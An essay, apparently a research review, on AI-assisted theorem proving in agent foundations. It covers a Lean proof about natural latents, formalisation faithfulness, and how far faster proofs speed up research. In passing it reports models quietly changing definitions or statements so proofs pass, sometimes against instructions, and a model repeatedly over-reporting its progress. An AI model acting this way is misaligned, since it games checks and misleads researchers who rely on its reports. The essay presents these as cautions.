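Their other main idea was to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The standard inequality for mixtures gave an upper bound on the stochastic error, but they needed a lower bound, and the reverse inequalities they tried gave a ratio that could grow without limit. They came close to a proof only for the simplest case, in which *X* and *Y* are both fair coins. In January 2026 they wrote that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture in the next year or two, and that the conjecture would make a good test case.

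### The Lean proof

It took seven months, and Lorell announced the result on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month trying different ways to get the latest language models to translate the problem into Lean and prove it. He later learned that the organisation Resolution had a similar approach. The theorem covers any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, and the constant is 1,771.

This constant is much larger than the 9 in the failed proof, and it makes the theorem useless for the two coins. The stochastic latent in that example has a total error of about 0.27 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 480 bits. A latent that keeps nothing has an error of 0.531 bits. The guarantee is informative only when the stochastic errors are extremely small. But nobody had previously proved that such a constant exists.

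Other people had failed with similar tools. One of them prompted Claude Fable in the background for about two weeks, and the model produced a claimed proof with a large constant. He didn't trust it and asked for a version in Lean. The model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and he gave up after a week of reports that it needed only a couple more sessions. Another person tried to prove the conjecture with spare capacity on his AI subscription and also failed. So Lorell's result isn't evidence that anyone could have given the problem to a model and expected a proof.

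People quickly improved the first proof. One contributor used Fable to lower the constant to 698, and a later version reached 96, with its contributor optimistic about getting to single digits. Lorell's tests had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838, slightly higher than Harwood and Gillen's figure, but another contributor raised the lower bound to 1.948. Both sets of numerical experiments had therefore missed the worst cases.

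GPT-5.6 did most of the work on a version for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number. Its contributor had read the Lean definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that the theorem covered only weak natural latents. With ten observations, you can recover a weak latent from any nine of them and a strong latent from any one. The proof was valid, but he had meant to prove the result for strong latents. He later added proofs for strong latents and for every case in between.

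### Checking the theorem

Commenters on Lorell's announcement worried about this kind of mistake, and one had seen models add assumptions to make a proof easier. There is unusually good evidence against such a mistake in the original theorem. Before the announcement, another researcher had translated the conjecture into Lean without AI. He wrote a small amount of code to connect his version to Lorell's and obtained a proof of his own statement from Lorell's files. He also ran the proof through Comparator, the program Epoch AI uses to catch cheating in submitted proofs. He therefore didn't need to trust anything a model had written.

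Someone else read Lorell's main statement and the definitions behind it and thought they were correct. Checking these by hand was feasible because the statement is short, even though the proof is long. A third person asked a team of AI models to look for exploits, and the models found none. This check is weaker, because one model may overlook the same things as another.

Models also helped check later contributions. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the version with the constant 698, it confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. But it also found that the new constant appeared in a separate theorem, while the library's main theorems still gave 1,771.

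### A counterexample from Claude

One contributor disliked how the theorem adds the errors together and would have preferred a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's and the constant applies only to the redundancy errors. Another commenter, who admitted that he couldn't follow the mathematics, posted a reply from Claude Opus 5 showing that this version is false.

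The counterexample uses the same two coins. *V* reveals *X* with a probability of 1 percent and is otherwise blank. This reduces the mediation error by 1 percent, from 0.531 to 0.526 bits. The redundancy errors add up to 1 percent of 0.469, or about 0.0047 bits.

Now look for a deterministic latent that meets the stricter condition. Keeping nothing is no longer allowed, because its mediation error of 0.531 is slightly too high. To see what the others cost, arrange the four possible results in a ring, so that neighbours have the same *X* or the same *Y*:

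(0,0) – (0,1) – (1,1) – (1,0) – back to (0,0)

A deterministic latent that keeps any information must separate some results from others, which means cutting the ring in at least two places. Each cut adds about 0.235 bits to the redundancy errors, because someone who knows only the value that the two neighbours share can't tell which side of the cut the result is on. The total is at least 0.469 bits, or 100 times the stochastic latent's total. If *V* reveals *X* only 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio is 1,000, and lowering that probability further can raise the ratio above any proposed constant.

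Lorell's theorem still holds because it concerns the sum of all the errors. For this *V* the sum is about 0.530, which is higher than for keeping *X*. Claude explained that a stochastic latent can switch at random between keeping *X* and keeping nothing, whereas a deterministic latent must always do one or the other. It also pointed out that the counterexample fails if the deterministic latent is allowed a slightly larger mediation error, by some fixed amount, because keeping nothing then becomes acceptable again once *V* reveals *X* rarely enough.

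The contributor agreed that his version was false and began working on a weaker one. The disproof was a much smaller achievement than the main proof, but arguably helped him more, because he could check it by hand and see why the condition had to change.

### A proof without an explanation

By contrast, people have so far learned very little from the main proof. Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company", and he attributed the number 1,771 to "gnarly black magic". He hadn't gone through the details carefully, which he considered both a drawback and an advantage of using Lean. The theorem shows that a good deterministic latent exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, and he said a constructive proof would be very welcome.

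One commenter asked why such a simple statement needed such an ugly proof. Perhaps a missing theory would make the argument short, and the Lean code contains hints of it. Or perhaps the conjecture is slightly unnatural and a better one would be easier to prove. Lorell replied that he had no idea but hoped to have a simpler proof soon.

This is why people kept working on the constant after the main question was settled. If the true value is close to 2, an argument that gives 500 probably loses a lot at every step and doesn't use the features that make the theorem true. A nearly exact argument would have to identify the worst cases and handle them efficiently. The person who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

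The Riemann proof drew the same complaint, but many theorems already depended on the hypothesis being true. Few results depend on the theorem about natural latents, so more of its value would come from understanding why it holds.

### Importance to the wider programme

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that the lack of this theorem had been a severe bottleneck, and that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. They planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrite their earlier paper.

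A year later, one of the contributors to the new proofs didn't consider the problem particularly important to the wider research programme compared with many other questions, and he found it funny that he had spent so many tokens on it. He had enjoyed the challenge and thought it was one of the trickier formal problems in the area.

Both views are reasonable. The theorem removes a gap between the stochastic and deterministic definitions of a natural latent. With a small constant, it would let researchers who find a stochastic latent in data know that a similarly good deterministic one exists. But it takes both definitions as given and provides no evidence that people or AI systems form concepts by finding natural latents. The programme would need that evidence to explain how different minds can understand each other.

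### Wentworth's reports on new theory

Wentworth has been much less positive about using AI to develop the theory itself. In a forum reply to a question about AI in agent foundations, he wrote that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. He said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they could combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, he found them almost always useless, and they produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

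In a follow-up after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, Wentworth reported that AI had started to speed up their programming dramatically even before that model. He found AI good at running simple tests of an idea, but otherwise still regarded it as mostly a better search engine. When someone asked whether Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better at new theory, Lorell said it was too early to tell. He was testing both and had found them clearly better at the things earlier models could already do fairly well.

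Lorell's proof shows that this description was too pessimistic about hard proofs, at least by August. Several researchers had tried and failed to prove the theorem for a year, so it was hardly conceptually simple. But the proof doesn't contradict Wentworth's main complaint, which was about new theory. Lorell already had the definitions, the conjecture, and good numerical evidence that it was true, and the models could use Lean to check each attempt. Someone who is still trying to decide what a natural latent should be has none of this.

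### Other results

Comparable results from the rest of agent foundations are hard to find. The nearest in decision theory is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026), a post whose author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. It is about people who can't rely on their own future decisions. For example, you might threaten someone with a punishment that would also hurt you. The threat works only if they believe you will carry it out, and you may not believe it yourself.

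Game theorists usually analyse such situations with the one-shot deviation principle. To show that a plan is optimal in a game with several stages, it is often enough to check that you can't gain by changing one decision and then returning to the plan. The post uses a variant of this principle to describe players who get stuck in a bad outcome because their present and future selves fail to coordinate. The agent with the red and green buttons has a related problem, since it chooses red because it expects to choose red on the other occasion.

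However, the author calls the central definition tentative and presents the work as a step towards a theory of credible threats. Unlike the theorem about natural latents, the work doesn't settle a question that other people had already posed. It is better evidence that researchers can use AI to work out the consequences of their own definitions.

No similarly prominent AI-proved theorem has appeared on corrigibility or logical uncertainty. This may be partly because few people work on these subjects and they rarely report failed attempts. Examples are easier to find in theoretical computer science, which has many more researchers and many more precise questions. *Even more on AI and math* describes an open problem from 2015 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved in 2026. The author had made only partial progress with the same model, but his colleague Ryan O'Donnell then used it to solve the problem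 fully. As with Fable and the natural latents conjecture, one person's failure with a model was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

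## Whether AI can find and judge new definitions

The models that helped Lorell prove the theorem about natural latents started from definitions that people had chosen. To produce a definition, someone has to come up with a concept, translate it into exact terms and judge whether the result captures what they meant. AI systems can do much of the translation, though not reliably. They have also come up with some concepts, mostly ones that mathematicians already had. Judging is the hardest part to automate, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores how well a definition captures the intended concept.

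### Translating an idea into Lean

AI systems can now write very large amounts of correct Lean. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely by itself. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what that theorem says, and Lean could check every step of the proof. But Lean can't check whether a new formal statement means what its author intended.

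*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum there. One plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. This version is false because a function on an empty set has no values and therefore no maximum. Another version reverses the order of two phrases, so it says only that for each point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since you can choose the same point. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements.

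The reversed version is the more dangerous mistake because it has an easy proof, which Lean will certify. A model will fail to prove the false version, and someone may then notice the missing condition. In a pilot study for the same paper, a leading translation system changed the meaning of 19 percent of the graduate-level statements it translated.

A model can change a statement's meaning while trying to get Lean to accept it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and then multiply two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean rejects the formula, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it, which corrects the student's mistake. The model did this despite instructions to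 preserve mistakes. If a researcher is confused about a concept, a model that made such corrections would hide the confusion the researcher needs to find.

In a funding proposal on the website Manifund, a mathematician reports a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician wants to translate existing AI safety mathematics, including Wentworth's work and logical induction, into Lean. To avoid this problem, a person would write the definitions and theorem statements, and AI would supply most of the proofs. The files would include sanity checks, which are simple facts that should follow if a definition is right. Readers could use Comparator to confirm that the AI had proved the original statements. This approach is useful when a statement is much shorter than its proof, as with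 Lorell's theorem.

Translating even a textbook statement into Lean involves choices. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation on 227 such statements and notes that one statement may have several correct Lean versions. It flags 18 that were false as printed or missing some context. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes reliably preserving meaning in translation as a major open problem.

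People can usually agree on the intended meaning of a problem in ordinary mathematics, as they did within days for Erdős problem 728, but problems in agent foundations may have no settled meaning. The Manifund author says the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

### Rediscovering a concept

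Most tests of whether AI can form mathematical concepts use old concepts, because researchers can then tell whether it succeeded. One of these is homology, a way of counting holes with algebra, which grew out of a mistake. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that for every polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. The correct value is 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of holes in the polyhedron. Henri Poincaré proved in 1895 that this value stays the same when you stretch or bend a surface. Mathematicians also needed a precise definition of a hole, which homology eventually supplied.

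*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could rediscover homology from examples and elementary algebra. The system proposes conjectures about surfaces made of triangles and tries to prove them. It uses the results and a changing collection of examples to decide what to try next. Its task was to find two definitions of Euler's quantity and connect them.

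The system received two matrices for each surface, one recording which points lie at the ends of each edge and the other recording which edges surround each triangle. Call their ranks, or numbers of independent rows, *r*₁ and *r*₂. If the surface has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* triangles, homology gives three numbers:

- *V* − *r*₁, which counts the separate pieces of the surface
- *E* − *r*₁ − *r*₂, which is twice the number of holes
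- *F* − *r*₂, which is 1 for a one-piece surface like these

Subtracting the second number from the first and adding the third cancels the ranks and leaves *V* − *E* + *F*. For the picture frame, the three numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the result is again 0.

The system completed the task. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, and the results supported their view that useful concepts emerge from conjecturing, proving and examining examples together. But the system had a considerable head start, because Euler didn't have matrices and these particular matrices already contain the information that homology uses. The researchers also knew which concept they were looking for. They chose an old one because interesting new concepts are very hard to recognise, and they consider it impossible to define in advance what makes a concept interesting.

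*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) addresses the choice of concepts more directly. It uses a language model to write rules that score how promising a mathematical object is, given the theory so far. These rules worked significantly better than hand-written ones for discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. Mathematicians have already decided which concepts matter in both areas.

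Other systems try to form new conjectures. *PatternMiner* (2026) trains small neural networks on mathematical examples, then uses a language model to identify the patterns they have learned, turn these into conjectures, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. One result concerned an existing conjecture that OpenAI settled soon afterwards. The paper predicts that good conjectures will become scarce as proofs become abundant. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) notes that it often takes a person to judge whether a machine-made conjecture is new and significant.

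AI systems may also need concepts less than people do. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) suggests that human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts because people are bad at computation. A good concept reduces the number of cases someone has to work through, but a machine can work through more cases instead. This might help explain why some AI proofs are so long and ugly. But for a researcher who wants to understand what an agent is, the concept is the most important part, and a proof that avoids needing it leaves it out.

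### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an AI agent, which had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their work.

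The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both graders rejected the results. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1.

The agents did start with reasonable ideas. Both graders thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

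The agents also had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later pointed out. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although one had about 110 hours left when it stopped looking for new solutions.

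This weakness would matter a lot in agent foundations. When utility indifference failed, researchers had to decide whether to repair it, change the requirements or try something different, and an agent that could only add caveats would have made little progress.

Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but newer models have since come out. The questions were about experiments, so the study is only indirect evidence about definitions.

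### Why definitions have no scorer

A scorer has to compare a candidate with a standard. For a cap set, the standard is the definition of a line, and for a Lean proof, it is the formal statement. For a new definition, the standard is an informal idea. To write an exact program that compares a definition with that idea, you would first need a formal version of the idea, which is what you were trying to find.

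A language model could judge without a formal standard, but then you need to know whether its judgement is good. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish this for their AI reviewer. It rejected every draft of two bad papers, but it might have rejected good papers too. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers.

Mathematicians often judge a concept by what people later do with it. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discusses the example of group theory, the study of symmetry, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that symmetry was involved. You can rearrange the variables in *ab* + *cd* in 24 ways, but this gives only three different expressions: *ab* + *cd*, *ac* + *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. This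 lets you reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. To do the same for the fifth degree, you would need an expression in five variables that takes only three or four forms, and no such expression exists.

Lagrange's idea hadn't solved the problem, so its value was hard to judge. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for fifth-degree equations. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries themselves, but the experts of his day rejected his papers. About two decades after Galois's death, Joseph Liouville saw that his notes might contain something valuable, and about two decades after that, Camille Jordan wrote a recognisably modern treatment.

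Experts who scored the two men only on famous problems solved would have put Abel far ahead of Galois, because Abel had already settled the question about fifth-degree equations. Yet Galois's approach grew into a theory that physicists later used to predict quarks. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, calls this a "hundred-year verification loop", and Sanderson agrees that the idea's value didn't come from immediate usefulness. Accuracy can also mislead in the short run. In his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, Patel notes that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the Sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's model with the Earth at the centre.

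Researchers can see the value of some definitions much sooner. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the right preliminaries. Researchers didn't need a century to see the value of the logical induction criterion either, since it implied many properties they already wanted.

Sanderson suggests that one might reward an AI for finding small concepts that are very useful. For instance, a program could measure how much a new definition shortens a collection of proofs. This would be easier in number theory, which has many proofs to shorten, than in agent foundations, which has few.

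AI could also learn from mathematicians' choices. *What makes a theorem interesting?* measures which theorems mathematicians single out in papers and formal libraries, and argues that this is a reasonable proxy for interest. It finds that mathematicians largely agree across subfields and that their choices are predictable. A model could use such predictions to sort through thousands of candidates. But a small field provides less data, and a definition can interest many people without capturing the idea they care about.

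Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, raises the related objection that a trained ranking system optimises an existing proxy, whereas mathematicians value concepts for what they might later build on them. In August 2026 he thought that no AI system yet chose which definitions were worth making, although nothing we know of rules it out. Even if one did, he expects that someone would still have to recognise a good choice.

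### Work with a measurable target

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses differences like these to predict which kinds of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) will be easiest to automate. He is most optimistic about tasks where success means improving a number, such as a test score. He is less optimistic about the ordinary sciences, where people can check claims by experiment, formal methods such as proof, or both. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. He points out that in philosophy and politics, people often argue for a very long time without agreeing.

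Carlsmith counts both theoretical work on the nature of agency and the search for formal versions of concepts that matter for alignment as conceptual research. Parts of agent foundations can move out of this category. For example, once Wentworth and Lorell had defined natural latents, formal methods could settle the conjecture, but people still have to think about whether natural latents are a good account of concepts.

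*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows how much difference a measurable target can make. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had AI agents try to mitigate ten known faults of language models, including deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it, see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

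For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of them. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was selected from about 150.

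These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed both shadow evaluations. The projects differed in other ways, but having a score to measure progress probably explains much of the difference in results. That score depended on human judgement. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, so someone had to choose a varied set that represented the fault well. No comparable set exists for corrigibility, and people would have to agree roughly on what it means before they could assemble one.

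Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic despite these difficulties. He thinks AI could do a lot of experimental research on how to check conceptual work, for example by testing ways for AI systems to help people evaluate arguments. He also thinks building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts probably won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

### Predictions about real systems

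If a definition led to predictions about existing AI systems, researchers could test it with experiments. Critics say agent foundations has persistently failed to produce such predictions, and they conclude that its idealised models may have little to do with real systems.

Researchers have replied that there are some predictions. One researcher used an idea similar to AIXI's preference for short programs to predict that language models would do reasonably well at predicting sequences generated by randomly chosen programs, without extra training, and they apparently do. Peter Bloem showed that first training a model on roughly this kind of data can improve its predictions of ordinary text.

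The researcher who made the prediction admits its connection to the theory is loose. The prediction is also about how systems learn patterns, so it provides little evidence about corrigibility or counterfactuals. Still, it shows that a very idealised theory can lead to experiments on current models, which weakens the broadest version of the objection.

Theories about concepts may be easier to test. If natural latents or condensation are on the right track, different minds that learn from the same world should often form matching concepts. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an experiment that could provide some evidence. Researchers would train communities of AI systems only on older mathematics, then compare the concepts the systems develop with those in human history. The systems might develop the concept of a group again, or they might do without familiar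 concepts such as functions. A small version of the experiment could show whether the comparison makes sense, but it couldn't establish that human concepts are optional.

### Partial substitutes for a scorer

Even without a scorer, AI can help test a proposed definition by trying to prove that the requirements contradict each other. For example, an agent designed with utility indifference won't give up any utility to change the chance of a button press. If you also require it to give up some utility to repair a broken button, and the repair affects only that chance, the two requirements conflict. Deriving a contradiction from the listed requirements in Lean is the kind of precise problem that AI can already work on, although the proof wouldn't show which requirement to drop.

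AI can also search for counterexamples. Claude refuted the stricter natural latents conjecture, which persuaded its proposer to try a weaker one. When people disagree about two definitions, a program could look for cases that satisfy one but not the other. People would then only have to judge a specific case, such as whether a ball rolling downhill is an optimiser. Collas compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch, because it doesn't show where to look next. The picture frame showed that Euler's formula was wrong, but someone still had to realise that the missing term depended on the number of holes.

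A third option is to derive many consequences of a definition and check whether they are acceptable. For corrigibility, you could ask for proofs that at least one useful agent meets the definition, that an agent which lies to avoid shutdown doesn't, and that every successor of a corrigible agent is corrigible too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for assumptions that nothing can satisfy and for statements that have counterexamples, but warns that finding many faults requires understanding what the statement is supposed to mean. It also cites the formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which needed extensive revision before the specification matched the intended behaviour.

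When a definition has a surprising consequence, the mistake may be in the definition or in people's original requirement for it. Thorstad, for example, believes it is a mistake to require that an agent never encourage anyone to shut it down. An AI system can produce the consequence and explain the arguments on each side, but there is not yet a reliable way to check its opinion about whether to change the definition or the requirement.

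## How much faster proofs would speed up agent foundations

If AI can prove theorems but people still have to choose and judge the definitions, the benefit to agent foundations depends on how much of the work is proving. Researchers who mostly prove theorems could advance several times faster, but those who mostly look for the right question would gain very little.

### Resolution's bet on theory

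Resolution, a nonprofit that started in mid-2026, is betting that AI can automate more of theory than of experimental research. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously held the same post at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before that. Resolution launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Irving explained his reasoning in an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI models are best at tasks whose results can be definitively checked, and proofs can be checked this way. He therefore wants machines to suggest conjectures, prove them, find counterexamples and run numerical experiments while people look for definitions, or "play in definition space", which he considers the most fun part.

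For example, he would like a simple mathematical model of how companies train language models. It might include only two steps, learning from a large body of text and then learning repeatedly from text the language model itself has written. A good version would reproduce some strange effects that researchers have seen in real systems. In one experiment, a language model trained to like owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second language model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. Someone has to decide what the mathematical model can leave out, but machines could do much of the work of deriving its consequences.

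Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. It plans to hire people who have that judgement. In its early work, it expects people and machines to take turns building up something large, as programmers already do with AI, rather than leaving the machines unattended as in the runs on Erdős problems. Its launch post says the founders aren't confident this will work in time.

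The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million. Resolution says that $108 million of this is guaranteed and the rest depends on its hiring and computing needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that in its first couple of months Resolution also found an office, grew to nearly 30 staff and merged with Timaeus, a research group that several of Resolution's founders came from. The grant shows that a major funder found the argument persuasive, which is weak evidence that it's right, but none of these developments is a research result.

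### The agent foundations team

Resolution's agent foundations team includes Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, whose work this field already depends on. They are working on concepts, trust and better foundations for game theory.

Gillen says one reason he joined Resolution was to use AI to speed up its research, but it isn't clear to him how much AI will help. He also worried that an organisation devoted to automating research might make AI more capable in general, which would leave less time to understand it. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this.

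He thinks his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if companies build superintelligence soon. Partly for this reason, he generally prioritizes delaying or stopping the race towards superintelligence over technical research.

### Tasks with a definite test

Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing, after the Riemann proof, that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky was mainly worried about one such task, making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which isn't enriched enough for a weapon, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

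In agent foundations, his claim would cover proofs and most counterexamples but not judgements about definitions. It is a very broad claim to base on one proof that an expert helped to guide. GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures, although every one had a definite test. But success rates on stated problems have risen so quickly that his claim is plausible as a prediction, even if it isn't true yet.

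Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised agents like AIXI, had been much more sceptical. In 2025 he suspected that much of the recent progress in language models was an illusion, and expected this to become clear before the models could complete tasks that take a person eight hours. By the end of the year he thought he had underestimated how far models that reason step by step could improve. He conceded a bet after Claude Opus 4.6's score came out in 2026, and said he was moving to research that might give results sooner.

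However, Wyeth wrote in late 2025 that he still hadn't seen a very convincing original insight from a language model and that he might be overcorrecting. The unit distance disproof has since weakened that reservation for proofs, because it connected two distant areas of mathematics. There is no equally clear case of an AI inventing a definition that a field then adopted.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

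Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on proofs. If AI makes proving a hundred times faster, those 30 days shrink to 0.3. The other 70 days stay the same, so the project takes 70.3 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

In general, if proving takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

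Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Here are the results for different values of *p* and *s*:

| Share of time spent proving | Proofs 10 times faster | Proofs 100 times faster | Instant proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
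| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

When *p* is small, a better prover hardly speeds up research. If *p* is 30 percent, even instant proofs would make research only 1.43 times as fast.

Nobody seems to have measured *p* for agent foundations. Altair describes his work in five steps, the last of which is proving theorems. If each step took equally long, *p* would be 0.2, and instant proofs would make him 25 percent faster. But *p* varies a lot between problems. Wentworth and Lorell had already stated their conjecture about natural latents when they spent most of four months trying to prove it. People working on corrigibility have spent much of their effort deciding what to ask for.

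It's also hard to say what counts as proving. Once someone has thought of an arm that presses the shutdown button, a machine could easily calculate that utility indifference gives the agent a reason to build it. Thinking of the arm is a different kind of work, though both probably happened in the same afternoon.

The formula also overstates the speedup if AI can prove only some of the theorems. Suppose proving takes 80 percent of the time, but the AI fails on theorems that account for half of that time. Then only 40 percent of the work gets faster, and doing that part a hundred times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4.8.

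David Africa, who worked with Irving at AISI, thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) distinguishes this from three other kinds of work: carrying out a clear plan, open-ended technical work, and deciding which directions matter. Africa believes most of his team's research agendas are stuck on finding precise questions. In three out of five, he says, the researchers explicitly state that they haven't found the right ones.

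He guesses that AI could make this third kind of work about twice as fast by suggesting definitions for a person to evaluate. That could matter more than making proofs a hundred times faster. Suppose researchers spend 30 percent of their time proving, 50 percent looking for definitions and 20 percent choosing directions. If proofs were a hundred times faster, they would work about 1.4 times as fast overall, and even instant proofs would still give a factor of about 1.4. If they also found definitions twice as fast, they would work about 2.2 times as fast.

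### Faster proofs and the search for definitions

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of the work leaves the other parts unchanged. This is doubtful in research, because people often learn what is wrong with a definition by proving things about it.

Suppose a researcher has to try ten definitions before she finds a good one. She spends two weeks devising each and two weeks proving what follows from it, so the search takes 40 weeks. If proofs were a hundred times faster, it would take just over 20 weeks, as the formula predicts. But the quick results might also help her see which kinds of definition are hopeless, so that she needs only five attempts. The search would then take about ten weeks, making her four times as fast instead of twice as fast.

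Cryptographers have worked in roughly this way. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit that hopes to define safety for advanced AI, and its founders include cryptographers. It says that definitions and constructions in modern cryptography develop together. A new protocol may reveal the right concept, and an impossibility proof may show that researchers need to restate the problem. Nayebi's work on corrigibility is a small example from agent foundations. He proved that a single reward wasn't enough, then turned to five ranked rewards.

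Fast proofs would also let people ask questions that aren't worth asking now. Few researchers would spend a month proving something about a definition they expect to discard, but many would do it if the proof took an hour. The share of time researchers now spend on proofs doesn't reflect this benefit, because they aren't attempting those proofs.

All of this requires someone to learn from the results and think of a better definition, and Wentworth found language models almost useless for anything new. So the number of attempts might fall by half on some problems and hardly at all on others.

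### More results than people can check

The same researcher could also gain nothing. Suppose an AI returns fifty theorems about each of her ten definitions, and she needs two weeks to understand each set. For each definition, she has saved two weeks of proving and added two weeks of reading, so the search still takes 40 weeks. This is plausible, because people were still trying to understand the Lean proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and natural latents long after a computer had accepted them.

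She could skip the reading, but then she might miss a serious mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving coauthored before he launched Resolution, argues that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety research even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a good answer. On some fuzzy tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong. If companies train AI to produce work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

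They also worry about how to combine many results, because results that share an assumption can all be wrong together. In agent foundations, if a definition of corrigibility doesn't account for some way of manipulating people, proving a hundred theorems about it won't fix the omission, although so many theorems might make the definition look well supported.

Theorems are also weaker evidence for a definition if an AI proves whatever it can than if people wanted the results beforehand, as they did with logical induction. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing down what a good definition must imply before the AI starts.

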